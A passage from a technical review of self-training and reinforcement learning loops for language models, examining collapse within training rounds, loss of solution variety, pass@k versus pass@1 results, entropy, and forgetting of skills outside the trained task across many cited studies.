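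Group-relative rewards, used in the popular method GRPO, subtract the average reward of all answers to a problem from each answer's reward. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, plain REINFORCE gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and the wrong one 0. Subtracting the average changes these weights to 0.06 and −0.94. On average, both versions push the model in the same direction, but subtraction makes individual updates less noisy. Switching to GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's final score, but the drop within rounds remained, averaging 16.5 points compared with 17.6 under REINFORCE.

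Adding early stopping to GRPO improved results by 2.7 and 3.7 points in two seeds. In the third, the model scored 65% in round seven, about 33% in rounds eight and nine, and zero by the end of round ten.

Three seeds are too few to rank these remedies. The intervals come from resampling the runs, so with three runs each interval stretches from the lowest result to the highest and contains the true median only 75% of the time. In Lin's data, control between rounds seemed to give the 7-billion-parameter model a 14-point advantage after three seeds, but only about 2 points after five.

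### How much of the collapse is real

The way Lin measured progress may exaggerate the collapse. According to an appendix, the score at each training step is the share of 16 answers that pass on one randomly chosen problem. Lin smooths the trends over five steps but uses single-step scores to judge the start and end of a round. If a model always solved a quarter of the problems, never solved the rest and didn't change during training, its score would almost certainly reach 100% at some point in a 50-step round, and it would end the round at zero three times out of four.

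The test of KL penalties is similar. It compared REINFORCE with no penalty, a fixed penalty and a penalty that grew from round to round, over three rounds of 50 steps each. The score peaked at 94% or higher in all nine rounds. Without a penalty, the rounds ended at 6%, 75% and 22%; with the fixed penalty, at 7%, 10% and 8%; and with the growing penalty, at 0%, 6% and 0%. Lin concludes that penalties make matters worse by tying the model to its degraded state at the end of the previous round. But the model with the fixed penalty scored 7% at the end of one round and 56% at the start of the next, with no training in between. The penalties clearly didn't produce reliably high final scores, but with no repeat runs reported, the experiment can't show that they did harm.

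A further test restarted training from models saved during the 200-step run. After 20 more steps, the model from step 50, the run's peak, scored 81%, while the collapsed model from step 150 scored zero. Lin takes this as proof that the second model couldn't recover. But the two models' scores averaged 27% and 24% over the 20 steps, and the step-150 model began at 41%, well above the 25% at which the original run had started.

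The ten-round experiments are stronger evidence of a decline. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.0% on a held-out Python test, and every method in the table ended below that on average. But the table's scores come from training, so the comparison isn't exact, and held-out tests of trained models suggest conflicting answers about whether training helped or hurt. After five rounds of plain REINFORCE, the model averaged 12.3% on one set of Python problems, about half the untrained model's 25.0%, and 41.5% on another (with an interval from 31.6% to 56.0%). A difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain this gap, because an untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% on the first set and 34.2% on the second.

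The C++ test doesn't show a general loss of programming ability either. After ten rounds of REINFORCE, one model scored 0.9% on Python but 22.3% on C++. Lin attributes the collapse to solutions becoming less varied and overwriting the model's earlier knowledge of programming, but the experiments tracked only pass@1, which leaves this explanation untested.

Training settings probably account for some of the decline. The REINFORCE runs had no KL penalty and didn't subtract an average reward, and subtracting one nearly doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's final score. Shafayat and colleagues used a similar subtraction and the same learning rate on another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. That model was still improving after 600 steps when true answers were used as the reward, although it was solving maths problems rather than writing code. But the models in Wang and colleagues' 15-round loops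 declined even with exact checks, so better settings may only postpone the decline.

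## Loss of variety and of harder solutions on the trained task

A model can get worse at the trained task in some respects even while pass@1 rises. It may use fewer ways to solve a problem, or stop solving problems that it used to solve once in a hundred attempts. This can also slow improvement in later rounds, since the loop can train only on solutions that the model still produces.

### Why loops narrow a model

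An ideal correctness filter, as in the theory behind ReST-EM, leaves the proportions among correct answers unchanged. Real loops keep a limited number of answers, and chance decides which ones. Suppose a loop keeps N correct answers to a problem, and the next model produces each kind of answer in exactly the proportion it had among those N. Let variety V be the probability that two randomly drawn correct answers are of different kinds:

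V = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of kind i. Drawing N answers leaves each share unchanged on average but gives it a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, and the average of pᵢ² rises by that variance. Adding this up over all kinds gives

E[V after one round] = V · (1 − 1/N).

With N = 10, ReST-EM's cap, variety falls to about 59% of its starting value after five rounds and 12% after twenty. A kind of answer that makes up 5% of the total has a 60% chance of being absent from the ten, and if it is absent, it never returns in this calculation.

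The calculation is idealised. A real model learns from thousands of problems at once, so a method that drops out of the data for one problem may survive in the data for others. Networks also don't exactly reproduce the proportions in their training data. This kind of loss isn't biased toward any particular answer, and it shrinks as N grows.

A filter that passes one kind of answer more often than another does lasting damage, no matter how many answers the loop keeps. Suppose a model uses algebra on 70% of attempts and lists cases on the other 30%, with the same split on every problem. On nine problems in ten, algebra succeeds 90% of the time and listing cases 60%. On the tenth, algebra always fails and listing cases succeeds 20% of the time. The filter passes 81% of the algebra attempts and 56% of the others, so each round multiplies the odds that the model uses algebra by 81/56, or about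 1.45.

| Rounds | Attempts that list cases | Pass@1, all problems | Pass@64, problems that need listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 73.5% | 98% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 79.4% | 56% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 80.7% | 13% |

The checker made no mistakes, and pass@1 rose throughout. A model that learned to recognise the tenth kind of problem would avoid the loss, so the size of the loss depends on how well the model tells problems apart.

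### Model collapse and the value of old data

Both effects also appear in research on "model collapse", the term Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used for what happens when each generation of a model trains on text written by the one before. Rare material disappears first, and later generations retain less and less information about the original data. (This is a different use of "collapse" from the sharp fall in a target skill.) Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) argue in *DIVE* that self-training loops run the same risk. The score used in these loops removes bad outputs, which stops some errors from building up, but it can also act as a biased filter.

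The main reply, from Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), is that the damage is worst when new data replace old data, and that keeping the original data alongside the new limits it. The calculation above gives a similar result. Suppose the pool starts with N original answers, and each round adds N more from a model trained on the whole pool. Round t then multiplies expected variety by 1 − 1/(N(t + 1)²), which quickly approaches 1. With N = 10, expected variety never falls below about 94% of its starting value.

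A growing pool only slows the effect of a biased filter, because every new batch still leans the same way.

### Entropy and reward

Researchers who study reinforcement learning often track narrowing through entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of each next token. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers eleven open models from four families, trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. Performance R and entropy H closely followed

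R = −a · e^H + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The formula implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy hits zero. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 1 and entropy starts at 0.35. Performance starts at 29%, reaches 45% once entropy has fallen by 73%, and can't go above 50%.

The fit alone doesn't show that a model must give up entropy to improve, since entropy and scores both change steadily during training. The formula also describes runs that used no method to keep entropy high, and runs that do use one can reach higher scores.

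Low entropy may matter most at certain points in a model's reasoning. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds that words which steer reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", have higher entropy than other tokens. Self-checking and rarely used solutions also tend to appear where entropy is high. A model whose entropy has fallen at these points will usually reason the same way each time.

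### Three loops on four tasks

The most direct test of narrowing in repeated self-training is *Progress or Regress?* by Wu, Li and Liu (2025), a different group from the Wu and colleagues who developed Meta-Rewarding. They used Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on four tasks: everyday questions (CommonsenseQA), school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH) and short Python programs (MBPP).

Fine-tuning each model on the task's own solutions produced M1. In each later round, the current model wrote 50 answers per problem, and a checker marked them. One loop fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, another used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and the last alternated between the two methods. Each round started from the previous round's model, up to M5.

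In all 36 combinations of model, task and loop, the best later model beat M1 on pass@1, by between 0.4 and 12.3 points. Scores usually levelled off or dipped slightly after the fourth or fifth model. Wu and colleagues report these scores for Mistral-7B, the model they used for most of their tests of side effects:

| Task | M1 | Best with fine-tuning | Best with DPO | Best with alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
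| CommonsenseQA | 73.4% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| GSM8K | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| MATH | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| MBPP | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 36.4% |

Taking the best of several models flatters small gains. On MBPP, which has 500 test problems, a gain of 0.6 points is three problems.

Wu and colleagues then asked whether the later models had learned to solve harder problems. They collected the test problems that a later model got right and M1 got wrong when each gave its single most likely answer. They then let M1 try each problem again, with up to 64 samples, and it solved nearly all of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that self-training mostly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce.

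That conclusion is stronger for some tasks than for others. On a five-option question, 64 random guesses will almost certainly include the right option, so CommonsenseQA could hardly have given any other result. Guessing doesn't help much with programs that must pass tests. But even there, a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64, and making it succeed reliably would be a large practical gain. The test also covered only problems that the later models newly solved, so it can't show whether they lost the ability to solve others.

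Variety fell in every loop. For each problem, Wu and colleagues measured it in three ways over the 50 answers:

- **Wording:** the share of word sequences, from one to five words long, that are unique.
- **Meaning:** one minus the average similarity between answers, after a small model called Sentence-BERT converts each answer to a list of numbers.
- **Equations:** the share of equations that are unique, for GSM8K only.

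All three measures fell over the rounds, for correct and incorrect answers alike. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than fine-tuning did.

The loss of variety appears to be real, even though group size biases the measures of wording and equations. A larger group of answers contains more repeats, so the correct answers look less varied as accuracy rises and their number grows. But the group of wrong answers shrinks, which should make it look more varied, and its variety fell too. The measure of meaning averages over pairs of answers, so it doesn't depend on group size in this way.

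### Transfer to harder maths

Wu and colleagues tested whether the Mistral models trained on GSM8K carried that skill over to algebra problems from MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy fell with fine-tuning and with alternation but rose with DPO. The relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened under all three loops.

The paper describes DPO's improvement as a gain on simpler problems at the expense of harder ones. The gap is level 1 accuracy minus level 5 accuracy, divided by level 1 accuracy. It shows that the gain was mainly on easy levels, but it doesn't prove a loss on hard ones. For example, if level 1 accuracy rose from 40% to 50% and level 5 accuracy stayed at 5%, the gap would still grow from 87.5% to 90%.

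Wu and colleagues got better results when they ran the alternating loop on a larger model, Llama-2-70B. Training on GSM8K improved its accuracy on MATH, although the variety of its answers still fell. They conjecture that transfer improves with model size. However, they trained the larger model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and that may also have limited the damage.

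*Reversal Is Structural* gives a different account of which problems suffer. It maps each maths problem to the concepts it requires and finds that the losses occur in rare skills that depend on many others. Common skills contribute more training examples, and because all skills share the same weights, updates that improve the common skills can weaken the rare ones. The example of algebra and listing cases works in much the same way.

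### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If self-training only makes existing solutions more likely, the starting model limits what training can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has this limit. They compared trained models with their starting models on maths, code and problems with images, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

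The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the maths benchmark Minerva, for example, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through 450 steps of training with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on another 821.

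| Step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Gains in accuracy don't have to bring this loss, though. In a comparison of six algorithms on the same problems, Reinforce++ reached a pass@1 of 28.0%, almost the same as GRPO at step 450, with a pass@256 of 69.7%.

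Comparisons of which problems each model solved support the claim that training added little. On a 2024 competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of the same problems and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20. The starting model solved 19 of those, plus four that the trained model failed. Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model gave the trained model's solutions high probability, though they checked this on only two problems.

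Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was about as random as the starting model's improved its pass@k slightly, but pass@k remained below the starting model's. Some solutions had apparently become less likely in a way that extra randomness can't undo. A KL penalty didn't help either. A small one left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

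Training on solutions from a stronger model had the opposite effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat its starting model at every k. This kind of training gives a model outside solutions, which it doesn't get when it learns from its own attempts.

The disagreement partly depends on what counts as a new ability. If training raises a solution's probability from one in 100,000 to one in two, researchers who allow 256 attempts will usually conclude that the ability is new, because the model was unlikely to produce the solution in that many attempts before training. With a million attempts, they would see that the model already had the ability and that training made it more reliable.

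### Longer training and checked reasoning

One reply is that most experiments stop too early. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained models for much longer and found that they beat their starting models over a wide range of k, including on tasks where the starting model failed every attempt. The gains depended strongly on how good the starting model already was at the task and on how long training lasted.

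More steps alone can't account for the difference, because pass@256 kept falling in Yue and colleagues' longest run. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, the later version of the method trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 3,000 steps in five domains. It used several measures to keep training stable, such as periodically replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with a newer one. Pass@1 and pass@k both improved. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that progress stalled or began to reverse after thousands of steps.

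Another reply is that some correct answers may be lucky guesses. The answers in the 2024 competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if a second model also approved its reasoning. By this stricter measure, the trained model they studied stayed ahead of its starting model even at large k.

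Yue and colleagues anticipated this problem and read the reasoning for the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the competition problems, the starting model had one for 5 of 6, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are too small to rule out a difference on harder benchmarks. But lucky guesses can't easily explain the coding results, because a program must pass every test.

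The model's starting point may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning merely sharpens a model already fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, whereas it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the pretrained model. But Yue and colleagues' maths models also started directly from pretraining and often fell behind only at higher values of k, so a test that stops at 32 attempts might miss the loss.

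### Gains hidden by losses

During training, a model can become able to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others, but pass@256 shows only the net change. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the gains and losses separately in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with eight attempts per problem, then tracked test problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

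Some of these changes must be due to chance. A model that solves a problem on 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the problem may look unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next. A second experiment, in which Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, is more convincing. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks, but it fell when the training used only problems that the model already solved more often.

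Part of the explanation is that further training on a problem the model already solves can barely raise pass@256. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 is already almost exactly 100%. The training still concentrates probability on the solutions the model produces most often. Later training also did little for pass@1. Going from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered average pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

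A model can learn from problems it never solves, although *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such problems give standard training nothing to reinforce. With GRPO, eight wrong answers all receive the same reward, so subtracting the average leaves zero. Yuan and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1. This lowers the probability of the wrong answers the model tried and raises the probability of other answers, some of which may be right.

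These results weaken the claim that training can't add abilities, but they come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set. They also don't contradict the finding that ordinary training often loses more rare solutions than it gains. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also found that training changed the model's outputs but did not reshape its internal representation of errors in arithmetic reasoning.

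### Rewards based on pass@k

If standard training focuses too much on solved problems, one remedy is optimising pass@k instead of pass@1. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. With k = 8, this factor is 5.6 for a problem solved 5% of the time and 0.06 for one solved half the time. Training therefore shifts to harder problems. It doesn't reward different solutions as such, because the update on any single problem has the same direction as for pass@1. Only the size of the update differs, and it becomes very small once the model solves the problem reliably.

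Since p is unknown, Yuan and colleagues estimate the factor from the number of successes in eight attempts. With k = 16, problems with zero, one, two and three successes get weights of about 6.0, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and those with four or more get no weight. They call the method Bayesian Boundary Gating and compare it with two simpler remedies, which were stopping training early and leaving out problems that the model solves in at least six of eight attempts. Every training run below put extra weight on penalising wrong answers. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256.

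| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.5%, 78.5% | 24.4%, 80.9% |
| 20 passes through the data | 38.5%, 73.7% | 38.9%, 77.9% |
| Stopped after 5 passes | 36.3%, 77.4% | 36.0%, 79.4% |
| Leaving out mostly solved problems | 37.9%, 77.2% | 35.0%, 80.8% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1%, 78.5% | 37.1%, 81.1% |

The new method kept most of the gain in pass@1 and restored pass@256 to its starting level. On a 2025 competition, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three of the 30 problems. The simpler remedies recovered much of the loss, and early stopping also reduces computation. The full method's pass@1 was one or two points lower than that from training for 20 passes. It therefore suits developers who sample many answers better than those who need one good answer.

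### Protecting entropy

Two other methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, slow the fall in entropy directly. They restrict updates on the small share of tokens that do most to reduce it, typically those that are already likely and that the reward is making more likely. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for an open training library, compares both methods with GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B. The average benchmark score was 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average improvement was only 2.0%. These results show that preserving entropy can improve accuracy, but they don't measure how much variety remains in the model's solution methods.

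Protecting entropy equally on all problems may be wasteful. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that easy problems benefit from sharpening, while entropy is worth preserving on problems at the edge of the model's ability. Yuan and colleagues weight problems in a similar way, leaving solved problems alone and concentrating on unsolved ones.

### Choosing varied training data

For loops that use preference pairs, Qin and colleagues change which answers go into training. Their method, DIVE, adds three steps to a DPO loop with a correctness checker:

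1. It keeps the answers from all earlier rounds in the pool, along with the new ones.
2. It discards answers that are very unlike the rest, because choosing for variety alone tends to pick poor answers and lowers accuracy.
3. It builds the training set one answer at a time, each time adding the answer that increases variety most.

They ran up to six rounds on Mistral-7B and reported the best round for each method. The table compares DIVE with the ordinary loop, both using 50 new answers per problem in each round. The variety scores cover correct answers only.

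| Measure | GSM8K, ordinary loop | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, ordinary loop | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Pass@1 | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Pass@50 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

DIVE made the wording of answers to GSM8K problems about 45% more varied with no loss of accuracy. But the added variety didn't help the model solve more problems. Pass@50 didn't improve on GSM8K, where there was little room to improve, and it fell by two points on MATH, even though there was plenty of room to improve. Anyone who wants to keep rare solutions should measure pass@k as well as variety.

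Qin and colleagues found that keeping earlier answers took fewer samples and gave more variety than drawing a larger fresh batch each round. Expanding the pool from 10 answers per problem to 60 over six rounds took 60 samples per problem in total when old answers were kept, and 210 when they were not. This fits the argument for keeping old data, although the old data here came from earlier models rather than people. Without the selection step, keeping old answers had mixed effects, and on MATH with 10 samples per round it slightly reduced variety.

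The experiments also suggest that random loss of rare answers isn't the main cause of narrowing. The ordinary loop lost more variety when it sampled 50 answers per problem than when it sampled 10, even though it trained on at most five pairs per problem in both cases. With more samples, more problems could supply all five pairs, so the model probably received more training. Variety among correct answers also fell most on easy problems, by 44% on the easiest fifth of the accuracy scale compared with 20% on the hardest. Both patterns fit Yuan and colleagues' explanation that models narrow when they keep training on problems they can already solve.

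## Forgetting of skills outside the trained task

A model that trains only on maths may get worse at following instructions or recalling facts. Researchers call a severe loss catastrophic forgetting, and they saw it in small neural networks as early as the 1980s. How much a model forgets depends partly on whether it wrote the training text itself, as it does in a self-training loop.

### How one update changes other skills

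Because a model's skills share weights, a small update that improves skill A also changes the score on skill B, by roughly

change in B ≈ η · (g_A · g_B).

Here η is the step size, and g_A and g_B list how steeply the scores for skills A and B rise with each weight. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose a network has two weights and g_A is (3, 1). With a step size of 0.01, skill A's score rises by 0.1. Skill B's score rises by 0.05 if g_B is (1, 2) and falls by 0.01 if g_B is (−1, 2).

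The size of the weight update also matters. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning changed the weights far more than reinforcement learning did, in every layer. When they undid a random half of each method's weight changes, average accuracy fell from 35.5% to 29.9% for reinforcement learning, but only from 29.3% to 28.4% for supervised fine-tuning. They suspect that the large and partly redundant changes from fine-tuning overwrite what the model learned from earlier reinforcement learning.

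### Why a model's own text moves it less

Training a model on a token raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The increase is proportional to 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90% and to 0.95 for one with 5%. Text sampled from the model consists mostly of tokens that it already gives high probability. Another writer's solution may be just as correct but use words, layout and steps that the model gives low probability, and training then has to raise the probability of all of these.

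*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple one-token classifier to show that fitting the style of training examples can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because it shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning avoids this in the same classifier if training starts with no preference among correct answers and uses exact gradients.

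Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, describe the advantage of training on a model's own samples in terms of KL divergence. The model in the earlier example gives one correct solution 30% of the time, another 10% of the time, and wrong answers 60% of the time. Removing the wrong answers leaves the correct solutions at 75% and 25%, and this distribution's divergence from the original is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If the training data instead come from a person who always uses the second solution, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both distributions contain only correct answers, but the second is much further from the original.

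Filtering a model's outputs for correctness gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model's own, as in the theory behind ReST-EM. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, repeated reinforcement learning updates end at the always-correct model closest to the starting point. Neural networks don't meet all of those conditions, so the proof explains a tendency toward this result but doesn't guarantee it.

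### The experiments in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. In maths and chemistry, the solutions used for fine-tuning came from stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

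The study measured forgetting in language models with six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense (two tests), truthfulness, general knowledge, following precise instructions and coding. Because a method can appear to forget little merely because it learned little, the study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. Scores on the six benchmarks hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new skill was maths. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when fine-tuned on chemistry.

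They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting, using a small network that they could train hundreds of times. The network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, and was then trained further on only the digits. Any label with the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 0 or 8. This meant that many different models could score 100%.

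The best predictor of how much skill at recognising clothes the network lost was KL(P₀ ‖ P), the divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. A curve fitted to it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse divergence, KL(P ‖ P₀), explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. At least in this network, large weight changes therefore explain forgetting less well than Yuan and colleagues suggest. For the language models, KL(P₀ ‖ P) explained 71% of the variation.

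A further test supports a causal link between how much a network's answers change and how much it forgets. For the digits, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels would change the network's answers least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Keeping the new answers close to the old ones protected the old skill, and reinforcement learning is one way to do this.

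Reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in two ways that could explain this closeness. It trains on samples from the current model, and it usually pushes the model away from wrong answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
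| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other models | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO. The two methods that trained on samples from the current model caused little forgetting and shifted the model only slightly, as measured by KL divergence. The other two caused more forgetting and a larger shift, whether or not they used wrong answers. These results are relevant to self-training because 1–0 REINFORCE makes the same kind of update as STaR and ReST-EM, except that it draws new samples at every step.

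### Whether old samples still protect

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested how fresh the samples need to be. (These are not the Chen and colleagues behind SPIN or the work on implicit rewards.) They used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three target tasks: following precise instructions, general knowledge and the Countdown number game. They measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy across the target tasks left out of training, competition maths and two safety tests.

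One of their baselines, Self-SFT, is a single round of self-training. The starting model answers each prompt five times and is then fine-tuned on the correct answers for two passes. The table shows the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points, for Self-SFT, fine-tuning on answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, and GRPO.

| Model and target task | Self-SFT | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
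|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Self-SFT caused less forgetting than training on the larger model's answers in three cases and more in the other three, so training a model on text it once wrote is not enough to reliably reduce forgetting. A likely reason is that the ideal filter assumes unlimited samples, while Self-SFT used at most five fixed answers per prompt. Training can keep raising the probability of those exact wordings long after the model has learned to answer correctly. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model also learned less of the target task, even with more passes over the data.

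Chen and colleagues tested Iterative-SFT, which draws new samples at the start of each training pass, on two Qwen models, with instruction following and knowledge as the target tasks. It matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy on those tasks and caused at most slightly more forgetting than GRPO. Fine-tuning on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning.

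The researchers ruled out two other explanations for GRPO's advantage. Removing its KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. Models trained with plain REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. When Llama 8B was trained on knowledge, its other skills fell by 38.5 points under supervised fine-tuning and didn't fall under either reinforcement learning method.

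Training on samples from the current model doesn't always protect old skills. Chen and colleagues ran a simulation with two bell-shaped distributions, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The equivalent of reinforcement learning left the old curve nearly intact when the new target was close. As they moved the target further away, this method began to cause forgetting too.

### What this suggests for ReST-style loops

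Neither study tested a full ReST or STaR loop, so what follows is an inference. In such a loop, the model generates samples at the start of each round, and each update then moves it further from the version that generated them. A loop that makes one pass over each batch is close to Iterative-SFT, while one that trains for a long time on each batch is closer to Self-SFT and probably causes more forgetting.

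If this is right, the amount of training between batches matters more than the number of rounds, and splitting the same training into more rounds could reduce forgetting. ReST would be riskier than its use of the model's own outputs suggests, because it reuses each batch for several Improve steps. Resetting may also be risky, because the original model then trains on a later model's answers, which may be less like its own.

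The ReST-EM results are at least compatible with this, since Singh and colleagues found no major losses on 23 other tasks after a few rounds. But their models were much larger than those in the table above and were trained with different settings. A direct test would keep the total number of samples and updates fixed and vary only how often the loop draws new samples.

### Limits of KL divergence as a predictor

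Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. Across all their models, tasks and methods, the correlation was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 in a linear fit. Part of the weakness may come from pooling tasks whose divergences differ greatly in scale. Training Llama 1B on Countdown with GRPO produced a divergence of 71 and no forgetting, while training Qwen 1.5B on knowledge questions with Self-SFT produced a divergence of only 3 and lowered its performance on other tasks by 14 points. But even within a single task, a smaller divergence sometimes came with more forgetting. When Llama 1B trained on knowledge questions, Self-SFT caused more forgetting than training on the larger model's answers, although its divergence was smaller (39 compared with 48).

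*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also reports mixed results. Models that moved further forgot more on one dataset but often forgot less on a biomedical one. Each correlation is based on only six trained models, so neither result is strong.

There is a theoretical reason to expect exceptions. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a small KL divergence from the original model on the old task's prompts limits how much the model can forget. If a task can only succeed or fail, a standard inequality limits the change in the success rate to √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of at most 10 percentage points. But KL penalties in training, like the measure in *RL's Razor*, use prompts from the new task. A model could stay close to the original on maths prompts and still change how it writes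 letters, so limiting divergence on the new task protects the old one only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough.

### Self-distillation can forget despite current samples

Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) trains on samples from the current model but gives much more detailed feedback than a reward. The model answers a problem, and a copy of it, the teacher, also receives a correct solution. The teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every point in the model's answer, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, after training on coding problems, SDPO gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO on three other tests. A later section covers how self-distillation can also suppress expressions of doubt.

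In a harder test of the method, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Denser ≠ Better*) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on four tasks in turn and tested it on ten benchmarks after each task. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who measured learnable information.) The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Start | After maths | After science | After tool use | After coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
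| GRPO | 61.6 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| SDPO, fixed teacher | 61.6 | 64.3 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 52.6 |
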